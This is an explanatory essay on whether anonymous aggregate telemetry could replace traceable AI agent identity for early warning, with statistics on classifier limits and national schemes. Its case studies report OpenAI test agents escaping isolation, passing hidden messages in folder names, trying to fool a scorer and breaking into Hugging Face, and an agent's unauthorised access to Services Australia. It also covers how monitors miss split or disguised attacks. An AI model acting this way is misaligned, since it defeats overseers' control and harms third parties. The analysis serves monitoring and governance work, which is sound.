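# Privacy-preserving aggregate telemetry as an alternative to individually traceable AI agents

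## What aggregate telemetry is and why it is proposed instead of agent identity

Aggregate telemetry is the regular release of counts or summaries of what many AI agents are doing, with no record of any single agent. Telemetry means measurements that a machine sends back from wherever it runs. In AI governance, aggregate telemetry is a possible alternative to agent identity, which is an identifier attached to an agent that leads back to the person or organisation responsible for it. The two have one use in common, which is to warn of a dangerous development soon enough for someone to act on it. A government that knew whose agents were doing what could presumably give such a warning, but it is much less clear that it would need to know who was responsible for the agents.

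### Agents, providers and operators

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent works out for itself how to complete the task. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* compares an agent to a robot vacuum cleaner that tidies a room without being told how. It also describes an Estonian e-resident who has Anthropic's Claude deal with the tax board and manage his bank accounts, and who steps in only to type the occasional security code.

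Such an agent has a provider and an operator. The provider is the company that runs the AI model and sells or gives access to it, here Anthropic. The operator is the person or organisation the agent runs for, here the e-resident. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also separates the developer who builds a system from the deployer who serves it to users, and both from the websites the agent visits and the firms that supply the computers. These distinctions matter for telemetry because each party has access to different information. The deployer generally has access to all of the agent's output, while a website receives only the requests sent to it, so anyone who wants to count what agents do will ask the provider first.

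Suppose three providers each count the sessions in a week in which an agent probed a computer system for weaknesses, and find 412, 95 and 1,310. The public sees only the total, 1,817, and can compare it with last week's 1,790. Nobody outside the providers learns whose agents these were, and cryptography can hide the three separate figures even from the body that adds them up. An identity scheme instead identifies individual agents. Someone issues the agent a code, a register links the code to a person or company, and a bank or agency that the agent approaches can look it up. The register doesn't record what the agent does unless somebody adds that feature.

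### The national schemes in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, Estonia's Prime Minister Michal promised that the country would be the first to give AI agents digital identities. According to the government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, his reason was that it must be clear who acts on whose behalf, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. An operator could then limit an agent's powers, for instance by letting it view data but not pay, or pay only up to a set sum, whereas today many people hand over all their access at once. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 12 November the cabinet approved an amendment to the Public Information Act that would let people register an "agent code". The aim, according to Äripäev's *Valitsus kiitis heaks kriitikat pälvinud AI-agentide agendikoodi loomise* (2026), is to distinguish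 a person's own acts from those of an agent acting in that person's name, and to tie the agent's acts to a particular human being. The amendment must still pass a vote in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament.

The draft sent out for comment made registration voluntary and limited it to private individuals, with one agent each. An earlier plan had included companies and allowed several agents per person. Even the narrower draft drew heavy criticism. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's e-government, sent in 11 pages and called the bill dangerous as drafted. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR News that registration is useless unless the agent also gets a means of authentication as strong as the national ID card, and that legislators were writing the law before a technical solution existed. The national IT association found it unclear who would be responsible for what.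 The Competition Authority and the Data Protection Inspectorate were also critical, and no ministry had approved the text by the deadline. Liina Vahtras, the minister in charge, replied that the law obliges nobody to do anything, and that passing it will have no consequences if the technical side proves too complicated or expensive.

Singapore has gone further in tracking agents within its government than nationally. The government's technology agency is building a registry that will track the ownership and activity of agents used by about 150,000 public officers, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry* (2026). Nationally, officials are exploring whether the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could also identify and verify agents. Four companies working with the regulator (GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google) demonstrated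 a version in October, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore explores internet domain system to identify and track AI agents*. In The Straits Times' *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*, the minister Jasmin Lau explains the principle behind these efforts: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." When a member of parliament proposed a national registry on 4 November, she answered that the work with industry would show whether one was needed.

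China already has a standard, though it is guidance and not mandatory. On 26 June 2026 its market regulator approved seven documents on how agents connect with each other, two of which cover identity codes and their management. The series is numbered GB/Z 185-2026 (Yicai, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, 2026). According to UDN's *大陸發布首套智能體互聯國家標準 擬建立Agent「數位身分證」* (2026), an official of the regulator named three problems: makers' incompatible interfaces, no common way to authenticate and trace agents (which invites impersonation and data leaks), and duplicated development costs. At a conference in Beijing in July, the organisers issued the first codes, more than 2,000, to agents in key industries. Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026) describes each code as "unique and traceable".

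Early warning is barely a declared purpose of any of these schemes. Estonia wants to know on whose behalf an agent acts, Singapore wants parties to a transaction to be able to trust each other's agents, and China wants agents from different makers to work together without impostors. Singapore comes nearest, since the debate there followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. To give early warning, a register would have to be compulsory, so that it included dangerous operators, and it would have to record what agents do as well as who owns them. The Estonian draft provides for neither. Early warning is therefore mainly a reason to expand identity schemes, and an alternative to identity would remove that reason.

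### Three kinds of visibility

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they describe three kinds of measures for getting it. Agent identifiers show whether an AI agent is taking part in an interaction, and which one. Examples are a watermark or an ID that the agent presents with each request to a website. Real-time monitoring is the analysis of an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs are records of that activity kept for later inspection. Each measure can be more or less intrusive. An identifier in this sense need not be traceable to a person, so the term is broader than agent identity, which is traceable to a person by definition.

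Aggregate telemetry can involve more than one category in this classification, because it restricts what the provider discloses. The provider monitors its agents or keeps logs of them, but releases only totals. The proposal to use it instead of agent identity therefore gives up one of the three kinds of visibility and relies more on the other two, since a person or program still has to read the activity to count it.

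Chan and colleagues concede that visibility measures can be costly and raise privacy concerns, but they argue that such measures are a necessary part of governing agents, much as audits are part of governing companies. They also note that a deployer could see everything its users type in but may choose not to collect or store it. They worry that companies providing access to agents would gain more power over society as people came to depend on them, and that a single company's agents might supply, say, both financial and legal services, which different agencies normally regulate. Chan and colleagues ask for more work on the measures, and on reducing their harms, before anyone adopts them. Monitoring by the provider would increase what these companies know about their customers, even if only the totals were published.

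### The civil-liberties objection to identity

Some people object to agent identity on civil-liberties grounds because agents can handle much of a person's private life. Vahtras's own examples were tax returns, bank balances and phone bills. If every act carries a code that leads to one person, anyone who can combine the services' logs with the register can reconstruct that person's private life. The objectors argue that the record does harm even if nobody misuses it, because people who know they can be traced will hesitate to send an agent to look up an illness, a lawyer or an unpopular opinion. They add that a register treats everybody as a suspect in order to find a few culprits, that a voluntary code becomes compulsory once banks stop serving agents without one, and that a database built by a well-meaning government passes to the next government, whatever its intentions.

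The strength of this argument depends on the setting. Citizens have never been anonymous to the tax board, and a code that distinguishes an agent's acts from the person's own may even protect the person. But agents that read, search, post or shop have mostly not had to give a name so far, so requiring the code there would take away anonymity that people now have. Recorded criticism in Estonia has focused more on security and liability than on surveillance, perhaps because the bill is voluntary, although Kivipuur complains in *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?* that nobody has assessed the bill's effects on data protection.

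### The two arguments

The case for aggregates can be put as a short argument:

1. Early warning concerns populations: what one needs to know in time is whether some dangerous kind of activity is appearing or growing among agents at large.
2. One can estimate the quantities that describe a population without knowing anybody's name.
3. So early warning does not need agent identity.

The premise about estimation is the safest. If an auditor randomly samples 10,000 of the two million agent sessions in a week and finds 200 of some worrying kind, or 2%, the estimate for the whole week is 40,000 such sessions. The 95% margin of sampling error is about 5,500 either way, and the auditor doesn't need to know who operated any of the agents.

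Chan and colleagues give good support for the claim that early warning concerns populations, though they were not arguing for replacing agent identity with aggregate telemetry. They write that some harms from agents are diffuse, meaning hard to observe and most apparent in aggregate. Their example is an agent that hires staff for a company over a long period. Bias in its choices may not show in any one firm's records, and its worst consequences may appear only when someone looks at how companies in general use such agents. Detecting harms like this depends almost entirely on good aggregate counts, and a register of agent identities is close to useless for it.

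Against aggregates stands an argument of the same length:

1. The gravest acts are rare, or are the work of a few operators.
2. Statistics that protect privacy hide exactly what is rare or belongs to few.
3. So they fail where failure costs most.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the premise about few hands because one company's agents did it. Ansper similarly says in ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht* that the agents that have slipped out of control so far belonged to AI companies, which ought to know best how to use their own technology safely.

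The premise that aggregates can hide one operator's attacks is right for two reasons. First, a few attacks barely change a large total. If one operator adds five serious attacks to the weekly 1,817 in the example above, the total rises by 0.3%, which is less than it normally varies from week to week. Those five attacks would stand out in a narrower category whose count is normally zero. Second, privacy guarantees are designed to limit what published results reveal about any one party, so they can hide a jump caused by one operator even in a narrow category. Differential privacy, the strictest such guarantee in common use, adds random noise so that published results barely depend on any one protected unit. How much it hides depends on whether that unit is a conversation or everything an operator does.

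The two arguments conflict less often than they seem to. Totals can reveal biased hiring, but no total, private or not, will reveal a lone operator who succeeds at the first attempt. The dispute is about grave acts by a few people that are preceded by warning signs, such as failed attempts by many people, the spread of a new technique, or a slow rise in some kind of request. If most grave acts have such precursors, and the precursors are common enough to count, then the population premise holds for these acts too and the case for aggregates is good. That case fails if the few people capable of such acts leave no such traces.

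Even where aggregate telemetry fails, agent identity may not do better. The operators most worth catching have the least reason to register under a voluntary scheme, and under a compulsory one they can avoid carrying an identity code by running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own machines. A code is more promising for careless operators, such as a company whose test goes wrong. It might have let Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents it was dealing with, but the break-in would already have been under way.

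The critics of the Estonian bill want to replace the code with something other than aggregate telemetry. Cybernetica asks for strong authentication. Mõtsküla, in *AI agents need collars, not passports*, asks for a narrow mandate that the operator can revoke and that identifies whoever is responsible. Chan and colleagues call identifiers, monitoring and logs complementary, which suggests using all three rather than trading one for another.

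### What identity is for besides warning

Agent identity also serves attribution, liability and containment, and aggregate telemetry is not proposed as a way to serve any of them. Attribution means establishing whose agent took an action. Chan and colleagues write that when malicious users do harm, enforcers will need some way to identify them and hold them to account.

Existing rulings and contracts already partly settle who is liable for what an AI system does. Mõtsküla cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, a provisional Munich ruling that treated an AI system's output as its operator's own statement, and the retailer Target's terms of use, which deem any purchase by its shopping agent to be authorised by the user. In each case, the company or customer behind the system was known. A bank approached by an unfamiliar agent doesn't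 know who is behind it, and Mõtsküla accepts that such an agent should carry a tag that leads to its owner. He objects to treating the agent as a person in its own right, because he thinks this would help its owner avoid responsibility.

Containment means stopping a particular agent and limiting the damage. This can be difficult because an agent may have started others to do parts of its task, and Chan and colleagues note that there are no good methods for detecting this. Shutting down the whole group requires a way to identify each agent in it. A weekly total might show a ministry that break-ins by agents have doubled, but not which agents to switch off.

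## What an early warning has to detect

Whether anonymous counts can replace agent identity as a source of warning depends on what the warning has to detect. The events of 2026 range from a surge of attacks on AI software to one intrusion by one agent, with several in between.

### Four quantities

An early warning has to come in time, but not so often that people start ignoring it. Judging whether a system can do both requires specifying four quantities in advance: the base rate, the size of the change to detect, the time available and the acceptable number of false alarms.

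The base rate is the share of all activity that is dangerous. Suppose providers run two million agent sessions a week, and in 1,800 of them the agent probes a computer system for weaknesses. The base rate of probing is then 0.09%, or one session in about 1,100. A low base rate makes dangerous sessions hard to count, because if a classifier (a program that labels sessions as dangerous or not) mislabels even a small share of the harmless sessions, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. The base rate also depends on which agents are counted. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, and about 700 joined the attack. That is a few per cent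 of the agents in those tests, but a tiny share of all the agents running worldwide that weekend.

The size of an increase matters because counts vary from week to week by chance. If the 1,800 sessions were independent of each other, the weekly count would have a standard deviation of about 42, the square root of 1,800. A common rule is to raise an alert at three standard deviations above normal, which here means 127 extra sessions, or 7%. But sessions aren't independent, since one operator often starts many at once. If they come in batches of 50, the standard deviation rises by a factor of √50, to 300, and the same rule requires 900 extra sessions, a rise of 50%. Small counts need proportionally larger jumps. A category that averages four cases a week will reach ten or more by chance about once in 120 weeks, so a week at two and a half times the normal level is only mildly surprising.

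The time available for a warning runs from the first countable sign to the point when the harm can no longer be prevented, and it can be very short. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes an apparently autonomous agent that took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes on one of the decoy servers that Amazon's cloud division runs to imitate commonly attacked systems. The agent had stolen and tested the decoy credentials within seconds of starting. A provider that publishes weekly counts two days after the week closes will report a Monday event nine days later, so weekly counts help only against dangers that build up over weeks.

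Publishing daily shortens the wait but makes each count noisier. With an average of 257 sessions a day, three standard deviations would be a rise of 19% instead of 7%, even without batches.

Under the three-standard-deviation rule, a count that follows a normal distribution gives a false alarm about once in 740 releases. A system that publishes 200 categories every week makes 10,400 releases a year, so it would produce about 14 false alarms a year, or about 99 if it published daily. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations cuts the weekly system's false alarms to about one every three years, but a change then has to be a third larger to trigger an alarm. Real counts have more extreme weeks than a normal distribution predicts, so all these false-alarm rates are too low. Fourteen false alarms a year is acceptable if an analyst spends an hour looking at a chart after each one, but too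 many if the police open customers' accounts each time.

### Surges, anomalies and single events

A surge is a rise in a known kind of activity well above its usual level. An anomaly is an unusual pattern of activity, whether or not the total changes. A single event is one act that matters by itself.

Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes two traffic surges of similar size, one from AI agents and the other from attackers posing as one. The figures come from Cequence, which sells bot protection. After a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, automated requests to a telecom carrier's sites grew within three weeks from about 100 a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agents signed in, read bills and put devices in shopping carts, and the carrier let them continue under monitoring. In October, an online marketplace received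 414,210 visits in a week, about 59,000 a day, from traffic using the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit was a failed sign-in attempt by attackers testing stolen passwords.

A total would not have shown the marketplace which kind of surge it had, but a breakdown by page and outcome would have, also without naming anyone.

The telecom traffic also contained an anomaly in browser versions. The agents presented themselves as ordinary desktop browsers. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but the share of automated traffic using it went from almost nothing to around 98% in 48 hours, as happens when one operator updates a whole fleet of machines. Someone watching only request volume would have missed this. The weakness of basing telemetry on anomalies is that somebody has to think of the right breakdown in advance, and few people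 would have thought to publish browser versions.

### Five cases

The following cases all start from the same ordinary week. All providers together handle two million sessions, and in 1,800 of them an agent probes a system for weaknesses.

1. **A surge across many operators.** Six hundred unrelated operators take up a new technique, and each adds three probing sessions a week. The count rises to 3,600.
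2. **One operator with a thousand agents.** A single operator starts 1,000 agents, and each runs one probing session. The count rises to 2,800.
3. **A single grave act.** One agent breaks into one important system in one session. The count rises to 1,801.
4. **One project split over many accounts.** An operator cuts a dangerous project into 200 harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over 40 accounts with several providers. Hardly any piece resembles probing, so the count stays at about 1,800.
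5. **An agent on its owner's own machine.** The operator runs an open-weight model at home. No provider sees the session, and the count stays at 1,800 whatever the agent does.

If sessions come in batches of 50, the alarm goes off at 2,700 sessions. The surge across many operators exceeds this by a wide margin, and the thousand-agent operator exceeds it by only 100 sessions. The other three cases fall far below it. Publishing the number of operators beside the number of sessions would distinguish the two cases that set off the alarm, since the surge adds 600 operators and the thousand-agent case adds only one.

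Amazon's decoys recorded a real example of the broad surge. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose about ninefold, from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Computertrends. The number of attackers may have risen less, because one attacker can make thousands of attempts.

### A thousand agents: the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the closest real event to one operator running a thousand agents. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they could fetch software packages from a shared store called Artifactory, and they used it to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set, and they looked for ways to fool the automated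 scorer. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave each other notes in the package store, then use it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team observes some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
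| 5 July | After an outage, responders find signs that agents had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI's responders; the store's maker hears of the flaw on 6 July |
| 8 July | With tests running again, agents find a new way to the internet and start a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion early in the week of 13 July |
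| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but nobody knows whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection | OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI took another three days to find out that its agents were probably the attackers.

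A count of the agents' messages, made inside OpenAI, could quite possibly have given warning of the break-in. METR found that within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents that were meant to be isolated should have sent none, so even a crude hourly count would have jumped on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the break-in began. But someone would first have had to define that count, and the agents were writing their messages as folder names, which are not an obvious thing to monitor. METR's figures are also limited because its data left out a small fraction of the activity, and the volume forced the investigators to rely heavily on AI agents for the analysis.

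A count of the attackers' actions would have been more confusing. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which has 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. Activity fell by 70% the day before the break-in, so anyone watching the daily count might have relaxed.

No one outside OpenAI had any activity to count, because the agents were the company's own and under test. Telemetry limited to customers' sessions would have missed them, so any scheme meant to catch a repeat has to cover what providers do with their own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several earlier alerts. OpenAI estimates that the system it has since deployed to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team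 more than a day before the breach, but METR's investigation did not cover that estimate.

### Small and grave

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agency learned of this in September, when OpenAI notified it, according to McMullen's *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. McMullen, who runs a company called AmanTrue and argues for verifiable agent identities, concludes that governments need records they hold themselves, because otherwise they depend on the account of the company whose agent was involved. The same objection applies to aggregate telemetry that comes from providers. Even a count limited to unauthorised accesses could not have included this one until OpenAI knew about it.

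The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was larger but still small. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them, with the AI doing most of the work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent. Thirty targets would show up only in a narrow category, such as attempted intrusions into named organisations, and only if the provider labelled them correctly. Labelling them was difficult because the attackers broke the work into innocent-looking steps and told the model it was helping with legitimate security testing.

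A split project spreads the same trick over many accounts. Related evidence comes from web scanners, though nobody has shown that these were AI agents. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise found scanners using the names of AI companies' crawlers while they searched websites for passwords and access keys. They came from 824 internet addresses in 795 separate networks, so a count by address would show 824 small visitors. GreyNoise saw that they all had the same technical fingerprint, meaning that their software made requests in an identical way, and could treat them as one activity without learning who was behind them. An aggregate can expose a split project if it groups sessions by something the pieces have in common, but a provider that groups by account will find 40 accounts with little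 of note in any of them.

Sometimes the counts exist and nobody reads them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a public service that scans web pages on request. Agents had used it to get round limits on their internet access, and the number of scans per day suggested that they had done so since at least 6 March 2026, two months before the earliest previously known incident. The agents also tried three times to hack providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Cable and colleagues published their findings on 23 September, more than six months after the activity began. They also knew about the July break-in when they looked back at the data, whereas in March a rise in scans on a security website could have had many other explanations.

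### Agents on their owners' machines

Hugging Face's own investigation of the attack is a harmless example of an agent that no provider sees. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. At that point they did not know whether the attackers had used a commercial or an open-weight model, so they could not have said whether any provider's count included the attack.

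Outsiders can count some of this activity with decoys and scans. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval, using other people's AI models so that the attackers paid nothing and risked no ban. Symantec found the agent because it contacted a decoy server. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, now counts the copies of 15 autonomous attack tools exposed online each day (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). The count doesn't include identities, but it will miss copies that careful attackers don't expose.

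### The botnet that appeared in Tor's statistics

The best example of anonymous counts giving a warning comes from Tor, a network of volunteer-run computers, called relays, that hides who is visiting which website. The Tor Project deliberately avoids learning who its users are, but it wants to know how many there are. Each user's software regularly downloads a list of relays. Some relays count these requests by country and report rounded figures, which the project adds up to estimate the number of users.

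Around 20 August 2013, Tor's estimate of its number of clients began to climb. A week later Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, told the project's mailing list that the number had roughly doubled, and by early September there were millions of new clients. People guessed that these were protesters, or users of a new browser from the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay. Dingledine thought a botnet, a large group of infected computers under one operator's control, was more likely. He argued that the number of human users could not have grown so fast, and that the new clients were hardly using the network.

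He was right, but the statistics could not prove it because they didn't show who controlled the machines, what the machines were for or which program had infected them. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT linked the growth to a known family of malicious software, which analysts could study on infected computers. Microsoft later removed the software from many of those computers.

This was an easy case in terms of the four quantities. The botnet soon outnumbered Tor's human users, and the increase of several hundred per cent lasted for weeks. False alarms did little harm, since an alarm led only to a discussion on a mailing list. A botnet of 5,000 machines would have been too small to distinguish from normal variation. Tor's counters also counted each infected computer as another user, which shows how one operator running a thousand agents can look like a surge across many operators.

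### What governments receive now

Governments mostly hear about dangerous AI activity through incident reports, which companies file one by one after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Deadlines in a voluntary code of practice range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other harms. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

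Each of these deadlines runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and companies are often slow to become aware. OpenAI found a connection between its agents and the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Counting from that day, New York's limit would have expired on 23 July, the European code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July, before any of these deadlines but too late to prevent the attack. In the Australian case, the agency did not hear about a June event until September.

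California's definition may also not have covered the break-in at all. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. One applies to a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which came early enough to be useful, fit these definitions even less well.

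SB 53 has two duties that go beyond single incidents. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. That report will be a form of aggregate telemetry, but a yearly report is far too slow to serve as a warning, and it will count only incidents that companies recognised and reported. The law also doesn't require companies to report how many agents were running or how many containment alerts they have in an ordinary month, so an official who had heard about OpenAI's two alerts, eight days apart, could not have told whether two was a lot.

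## Reading agents' activity in order to count it

Before a provider can tell an official how many dangerous sessions it has in an ordinary month, a person or a program has to read everyone's sessions and decide which ones are dangerous, even though the published total names nobody. An agent testing the password-reset page of an online shop, for example, sends much the same requests whether it works for the shop's security team or for a thief.

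### From session to tally

A session goes through roughly six steps on its way into a weekly total.

| Step | What happens | Who or what sees the content |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The provider's servers process the prompts, the model's answers and the agent's actions, and keep them for anything from seconds to weeks | The provider's machines |
| Screening | A cheap program checks every session for signs of danger | That program |
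| Labelling | A slower language model examines the sessions that the screen picked out and gives each a category | That model |
| Checking | People read some of the flagged sessions and correct wrong labels | A few approved reviewers |
| Tallying | A program adds up the labels in each category | Nobody, since only labels remain |
| Release | The provider sends out the total | Nobody |

Techniques that make statistics private, such as secure addition and random noise, protect the last two steps. The first four steps contain the content, and rules about access are their main protection. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out such rules for the company's most capable models. By default, no employee can read a stored conversation. A small set of approved reviewers can read one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

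The label can also depend on who the operator is. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI restricts large-scale searches for software flaws by agents, but only for users outside its programme for vetted security researchers. A provider that wants to count attacks but not authorised tests therefore has to know something about its customers, even if the total it releases doesn't mention them.

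### A hundred dangerous sessions in a billion

Suppose agents become so common that providers handle a billion sessions a day, and 100 of these are dangerous. A classifier flags 95% of the dangerous sessions (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

Each day the classifier produces 95 true flags and about a million false ones, so only one flag in about 10,500 is right. The false flags can't simply be subtracted from the total, because their number varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 (the square root of a million). If dangerous sessions double overnight, the classifier flags 95 more, which is a tenth of one standard deviation. Under the three-standard-deviation rule, dangerous sessions would have to rise more than thirtyfold, from 100 to about 3,260 a day, to set off an alarm. Even if the counts were added up over many days,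 a doubling would have to last almost three years to stand out from chance.

Better recall hardly matters here, since a classifier that caught every dangerous session would add five flags a day. What matters is the false-positive rate:

| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Standard deviation of the daily count | Size of a doubling, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
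| 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 | 707 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1.1 million | 909 | 32 | 3 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 14 | 6.8 |

So a classifier can show a doubling within a day if it errs on about one harmless session in 1.1 million, or 1,100 times less often than the one in the example. Even then, the doubled count would pass the threshold only about half the time. To catch nine doublings in ten, the classifier could err on no more than one harmless session in 2.7 million. A classifier that errs once in 100,000 would need about ten days to show a doubling.

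These figures optimistically assume that the classifier's error rate never changes. If a new computer game or a change in how people phrase their requests moves the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.10001%, that adds 100 flags a day, as many as a doubling of the real danger would. Nobody could measure the error rate precisely enough to correct for this, because estimating the expected number of false flags to within 100 a day would require running the classifier on about 100 billion sessions already known to be harmless.

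More common kinds of danger are much easier to count. In the ordinary week of two million sessions, 1,800 of which probe a system for weaknesses, the same classifier produces about 1,710 true flags and 2,000 false ones. If sessions are independent, an 11% rise in probing triggers the alarm. If the probing comes in batches of 50, the alarm requires about 870 extra flags. The surge across many operators adds 1,710 flags and the operator with a thousand agents adds 950, so both still trigger it, the second narrowly. The single grave act adds at most one flag. A classifier that examines each session separately will label most pieces of the split project harmless, and it never receives the session on the owner's own machine.

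### What providers' classifiers achieve

Providers already screen a great deal of traffic, mainly to block dangerous answers. To save computing, they usually run a light check on everything and a heavier one on whatever the first picks out. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's classifiers, traces this approach to a 2001 method for finding objects in pictures, which quickly ruled out the many areas with nothing to find. The paper cites work in which the first check was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and the second was a language model. The combined system kept most of the language model's performance and used little more computing than the probe alone.

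OpenAI monitors for biological, chemical and cyber dangers in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a second model trained to reason about safety matches the response to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Accounts that pass a certain threshold may get deeper automated review, and sometimes human review. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that examines the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. This system covers outside customers' use of tools, at "significant compute cost".

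According to Anthropic's figures, blocking now takes far less computing than it did. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which the company trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) needs 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation did. That fits Anthropic's own estimate of about 1% of computing on one of its large models, reported in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models.

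Classifiers that only count could be slower and better than those that block answers, because they could run overnight instead of while the customer waits. Anthropic's system for summarising how people use its models can analyse 100,000 conversations for $48.81, according to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). At that price, analysing a billion conversations a day would cost about $490,000 a day. Long agent sessions would presumably cost more than chats.

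Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. In Anthropic's first evaluation, attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked, but the attempts were synthetic. In an outside test, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and 4.7% of harmless ones. OpenAI also tests its misuse monitor on deliberately difficult cases, so those results don't measure the share of misuse it catches in ordinary traffic either.

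The most useful false-positive figure comes from a month of real traffic, in which Anthropic's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, according to *Exstill*. That rate, one in 2,000, is still about 550 times too high to show a doubling from 100 to 200 in a billion. The gap may be wider for agents, because an agent session can contain many queries. If a session contains 100 harmless queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is nearly 5%. A provider that wants to count sessions would have to judge each session as a whole.

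A second stage that rechecks everything the first stage flags can close much of the gap. In the billion-session example, suppose a more careful model also has 95% recall and wrongly confirms only one in 1,000 of the million false flags. About 90 true flags and 1,000 false ones remain, so a doubling of true cases would now raise the count by 2.7 standard deviations. But the two stages may make the same mistakes, since a conversation that looks dangerous to one model may well look dangerous to another. The second stage also can't recover anything the first one missed.

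People could then check the remaining 1,090 sessions. At ten minutes each, this would take 23 people working eight-hour shifts, and it would remove most of the false flags from the count. But strangers would read about 1,000 sessions a day belonging to customers who had done nothing wrong. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, also worry about the reviewers. They write that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

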